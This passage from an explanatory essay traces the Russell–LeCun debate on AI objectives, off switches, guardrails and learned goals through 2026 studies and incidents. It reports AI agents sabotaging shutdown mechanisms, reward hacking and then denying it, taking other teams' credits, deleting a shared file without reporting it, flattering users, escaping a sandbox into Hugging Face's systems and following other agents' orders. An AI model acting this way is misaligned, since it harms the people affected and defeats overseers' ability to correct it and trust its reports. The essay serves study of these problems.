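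Diminishing returns are the usual reason. Suppose a change of $x$ in either of two goods is worth $1-e^{-x}$ to people, and every gain in one reduces the other by the same amount. A robot that raises the first good by 1 lowers the total value by about 1.1. If it raises that good by 5, the total falls by about 146. If people valued every unit equally, the trade would leave the total unchanged and the theorem would not apply.

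Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human replace the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee improvement, since between two checks the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a stated one. They prove that updating brings steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. Each new objective must also contain the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the value of a little more of an attribute divided by the resources it uses. At the start of the example, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for well-being. At the best point, all four attributes have equal sensitivity, and the human should stop the robot. If the human first checks at the later stage, the whole gain has already been lost.

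This is good support for LeCun's view that objectives can be incomplete as long as people keep updating them. But the human in the model sees the full state of the world at every check, including the well-being that the designers left out of the objective because they couldn't measure it. The guarantee also requires a robot that doesn't interfere with the updates, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Russell's coffee robot breaks that condition.

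### A machine unsure of its objective

Russell proposes giving up the fixed objective. Quanta Magazine summarises the three principles from his book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off or wait for a human's decision, shows why the uncertainty matters.

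Suppose the robot believes an act is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a human who judges correctly allows the act when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7. The robot therefore keeps its off switch because doing so helps it achieve its own aim.

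Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $0.7(1-e) - 0.6e$, or $0.7 - 1.3e$. The incentive to wait depends heavily on how sure the robot is:

| Robot's belief that the act is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
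| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | about 46% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.889 | about 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

A doubtful robot puts up with a very unreliable human. A robot that is 99% sure overrules anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty, and a certain robot has nothing to gain from waiting even for a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

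$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative, and $\dot\pi$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as its value rises. $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as the robot's doubt grows and as the human's decisions track the act's value more closely. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

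Sometimes the robot should overrule the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot with a mistaken but confident belief would treat a competent adult the same way. A robot that is too uncertain about what people want, on the other hand, is not very useful to them. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which gives companies a commercial reason to build machines that are too certain about what people want.

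The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. Russell named two further difficulties to Quanta Magazine: people act too irrationally to reveal their preferences clearly, and their preferences change.

LeCun came close to this proposal. He wrote that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them to behave. That would make correction possible, but it wouldn't give the machine a reason to allow correction. Russell's design is meant to supply that reason, though LeCun could fairly call it another safeguard that sensible designers would include.

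### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

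OpenAI did test the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users liked it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, as the new reward did, so one of the main checks could miss the same problems as the reward.

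The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This episode strongly supports Russell's reply. Capable people used reinforcement learning on a system that deals with the public, and it learned to please users in ways that were bad for them. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the designers knew what they wanted and still rewarded something else. The episode also complicates LeCun's remedy of adding new terms to an objective, because a new term helped cause the problem.

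LeCun can point out that OpenAI reversed the update within about five days of starting to release it. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking future releases. But this case was easy to correct because the flattery was visible to anyone who used the model, the old version was still available, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement.

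### Agents that cheat

LeCun also replied to Russell in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. By late 2026, companies were deploying agents that choose their own steps, and testers could measure those agents' rate of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend.

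The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

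| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

LeCun's side can point to the best results in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and even the upper end of its uncertainty range, 7.8%, is well below the older model's score. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal. Russell's side can answer that even the best model still cheats. If its rate held in everyday use, it would cheat on about 8,000 of every million tasks. The gap between developers also matters, because one company's safeguards don't protect another company's customers.

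In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The cheating rates in its cybersecurity tests were 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks differ. The models also often failed to admit the cheating when testers asked about it, which is more worrying for LeCun's argument because people can only correct problems they notice.

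Noticing a problem may not be enough to correct it when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments show that agents can go on using a cheat after people have caught and rejected it. They don't refute LeCun, because a label is a much weaker correction than the change of objective he had in mind.

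## Later versions of the argument and what real systems have shown

LeCun had advised adding safeguards, and after 2019 he developed that advice into a design for a whole AI system, described in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He calls the approach *objective-driven AI*. Such a system has explicit objectives, some of which act as guardrails. It predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the one that best meets those objectives.

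### Planning around guardrails

The design has six modules, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), and three of them matter most here. The *world model* predicts how the world would change after a given action. The *cost module* converts each predicted state into a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. The *actor* searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, takes the first step and then plans again. In simplified form, it looks for the actions $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ that minimise

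$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{IC}(s_t)+\mathrm{TC}(s_t)\big],\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $f$ is the world model and $s_t$ is the state it predicts at step $t$. IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training cannot change. It covers immediate harms, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a coded rule. TC is the trainable critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic cost so the actor can account for consequences beyond the steps it simulates.

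In a 2023 interview with TIME, LeCun said that such a system could not, by construction, produce an output that breaks a guardrail. A hard guardrail is stronger than the penalties in the coffee example, which a large enough reward could outweigh. Before comparing plans, a robot with a hard guardrail rejects any that include disabling the human, however valuable the errand.

But the robot can still jam its switch if no guardrail covers that, and it can reject a harmful plan only if its world model predicts the harm. Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous. Suppose the actor considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 break a guardrail and would fetch the coffee more reliably than any safe plan. The world model has a 1% chance of missing each violation, independently of the others. A plan picked at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an undetected violation. But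 the actor picks the best plan that passes the check, so it will pick a violation if at least one of the 100 passes. The chance of that is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews the research on systems that plan this way and concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't make them safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents and found that relying more on predicted consequences did not steadily improve safety. Those agents were not built to LeCun's design, so the tests are only indirect evidence about it.

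LeCun acknowledged more difficulty in the TIME interview than he had in 2019. He called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system. He compared predicting an immediate takeover to imagining that engineers in 1960 would put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, which he said would be stupid. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made flying safe.

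In this version, as in Pinker's argument, the stupid mistake is skipping the tests. But LeCun granted that making a jet reliable takes real talent, which makes it harder to say that only a fool would get a safeguard wrong. He still thought guardrails were easier to design than people had claimed, because the work resembles writing laws. Laws have gaps too, but courts can interpret a badly worded law when an unexpected case comes up, whereas a hard-wired rule applies as written until someone rewrites it.

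### Byrnes's criticism

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued that LeCun's paper leaves out the hardest part, which is what to put in the intrinsic cost. The paper suggests equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure at human joy or praise. Byrnes pointed out that the first three give a machine reasons to seek power. For example, if a low battery adds to the machine's intrinsic cost and people might refuse to recharge it, the machine can lower its expected cost by taking control of the power supply.

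In 2015, LeCun told the BBC that nobody had reason to build human drives such as self-preservation and the need for food into robots. By 2022 he was proposing versions of both, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier position.

A defender could remove hunger and pain from the design. Byrnes replied that the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. The social drives would then have to restrain the others, so he tried to work out how engineers might build them. In his version, people score video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they show. Engineers train a network to reproduce those scores, then freeze it and install it in the cost module. A machine could get high scores from that network by keeping people drugged and delirious so that they praised it all day.

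The machine would also search for such loopholes, because the actor looks for whatever the network and the critic score best. Byrnes imagined a machine that edits videos of happy people until some odd texture gets an absurdly high score from the network. Engineers can't test in advance for every strange input that a capable planner might find.

Byrnes was criticising his own guess at details LeCun had not supplied. He claimed that nobody could yet write an intrinsic cost (IC) that gives strong reason to expect a machine to be both controllable and highly capable. The equation above shows where guardrails would go, but the difficulty is in writing IC. Byrnes didn't claim the problem was unsolvable. Human brains evidently produce some kindness, so there is a mechanism to find.

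### When training produces a different goal

The 2019 thread was mostly about which objectives people would write. But engineers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal directly into it. The goal the trained system pursues, its *learned objective*, can differ from the objective they used for scoring.

Suppose engineers train the coffee robot with a perfect reward, including a heavy penalty for interfering with people, and a supervisor watches every training run. The robot could learn never to interfere, or it could learn not to interfere while someone is watching. Both behaviours earn the same reward, so nothing in the training favours the first over the second. The designers may therefore build a dangerous machine even though they chose the right objective and included the right safeguard.

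LeCun's jet comparison relies on testing, which helps if the tests include situations where the two robots behave differently. If a fault shows up once in 10,000 runs, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it, and engineers need about 30,000 to cut that chance to 5%. If the robot can tell a test from real use, any number of tests may miss the fault.

Objective-driven AI is a serious answer to part of this problem, because the actor uses the written cost every time it plans. But the critic, which estimates future cost, is learned. If it wrongly estimates a low future cost for a strange plan, the actor may choose that plan even though the intrinsic cost is exactly what the designers wanted.

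### LeCun and Bengio in 2026

LeCun's more recent disagreement with Bengio centers on learned objectives. By LeCun's account, Bengio said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective.

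LeCun agreed with Bengio that large language models are intrinsically unsafe. His reason was that "they don't have any objectives and merely emulate the humans who produced the text" used to train them. He proposed instead building systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

Bengio thinks such models do have goals, and that this is the problem. He told the World Economic Forum (2026) in April that AIs have "goals that we did not put in" and that go against people's instructions. In another World Economic Forum interview, he named pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, as one possible source of self-preservation. That is close to LeCun's explanation, since people want to survive and a model that imitates them may act as if it wants to survive too.

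LeCun's description fits a model that has only been pre-trained. It is less accurate for the agents of 2026, which companies also train with reinforcement learning to complete tasks. That training has an objective, even if it isn't written in the finished system's code.

In 2019, Bengio was uncertain whether people could handle misaligned machines but thought it reasonable to hope they could. He told Fortune (2026) in January that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem, but he is now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates what is true and has no preference about what happens. The non-profit research organisation LawZero is developing it.

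One part of the method in Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) is to rewrite the training data so that verified facts have a different form from claims people have made. Engineers can then ask the system what is true instead of what a person would say. Bengio says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

LeCun and Bengio are closer than LeCun's reply suggests. Bengio does give his system an objective, since he says it should have none "besides being truthful". He wants to avoid an objective that ranks states of the world. If asked about the coffee errand, a Scientist AI would report that leaving the human alone succeeds with probability 0.904 and disabling the human with probability 1, and it would have no preference about which one happens. Someone could still connect it to a robot that always carries out the option most likely to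 succeed, which would recreate the original danger.

The same predictor could also help LeCun, because his guardrails need honest and accurate forecasts of harm, which Bengio is trying to produce. Bengio expects Scientist AI to guard against harmful AI systems in the short term. In 2019, LeCun said specialised defensive machines would do that job.

### Do models resist being shut down?

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and continued with the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and attributed this to ambiguous instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often treated the warning as part of a puzzle. When the two researchers stated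 clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

This is good evidence against an innate survival drive in that experiment, but Russell's argument does not depend on one. A model that disables its off switch because it gives finishing the problems higher priority is behaving much like the coffee robot. A clearer instruction was enough to fix the behavior, which supports LeCun.

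*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a test designed to reduce this ambiguity. Ten models attempted seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Two of the tasks involved shutdown controls. In one of these, an agent had to finish some analyses before a virtual machine's scheduled retirement, and could either request an extension or tamper with the controls. The shortcut in another of the seven tasks was to take a different team's cloud-computing credits. Each task had eight versions, and every model tried each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

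The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the version, as these six of the eight show:

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
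| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Vague rules more than tripled the rate, so ambiguity explains some of this. It can't explain the last row, where the rules were clear but the agent couldn't finish the task without breaking them. In 83 of the 86 cases, the records showed a shortcut aimed at completing the task, and in 69 of those the agent had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting. The total overstates disobedience, since 18 of the 86 cases come from versions that allowed the shortcut.

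Imitation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at the University of California found models acting to preserve one another, and suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* nearly stopped taking the shortcut once it became useless, which is hard to explain if they were just acting out stories about rebellious machines. But they could be imitating ordinary office workers, who also bend rules mainly when it helps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that their results don't prove the instrumental convergence thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

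The differences between models favour LeCun. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none in 168 runs each. When the official ways of covering a cloud budget shortfall were blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished instead of taking another team's credits. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took shortcuts 13 out of 18 times in blocked tasks. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 out of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the problem. These simple safeguards had a large effect, though 4 out of 18 would be an alarming rate in a machine that could do serious damage.

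### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers.

As in *Instrumental Choices*, the trouble was concentrated in tasks the agents couldn't complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

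OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". LeCun disagreed in an October interview with Fortune (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. He had "zero concerns" about the recent run of such incidents, which he considered totally preventable.

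If LeCun means that the agents pursued the score they were given, his reading supports Russell's argument, because capable people would then have given a powerful system an objective that left out what they cared about. But OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were pursuing their own mistaken idea of the objective rather than the real score. Most had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their score.

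Some agents in the group recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join. One stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, but went ahead when another agent told it to. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss". But for several days in July, OpenAI's agents took instructions from each other. His 2019 remark that essentially no AI was autonomous is out of date.

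LeCun has a strong case that the incident was preventable. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system was not running on these tests. If it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI agrees that the incident should never have happened.

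But the 2019 objection was a prediction about how capable builders would behave, and in this case one of the world's most capable AI companies had working safeguards and left them off for an understandable reason. Staff had also noticed some of the early warning signs in late May, about seven weeks before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate in July. LeCun now says that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, people can be able to build powerful AI without being competent to contain it, contrary to what his original argument assumed.

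His jetliner comparison holds up better. Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly, required monitoring, and trained models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. People found and corrected the failure, as LeCun expects them to, while the agents responsible were still weak enough for OpenAI to stop.
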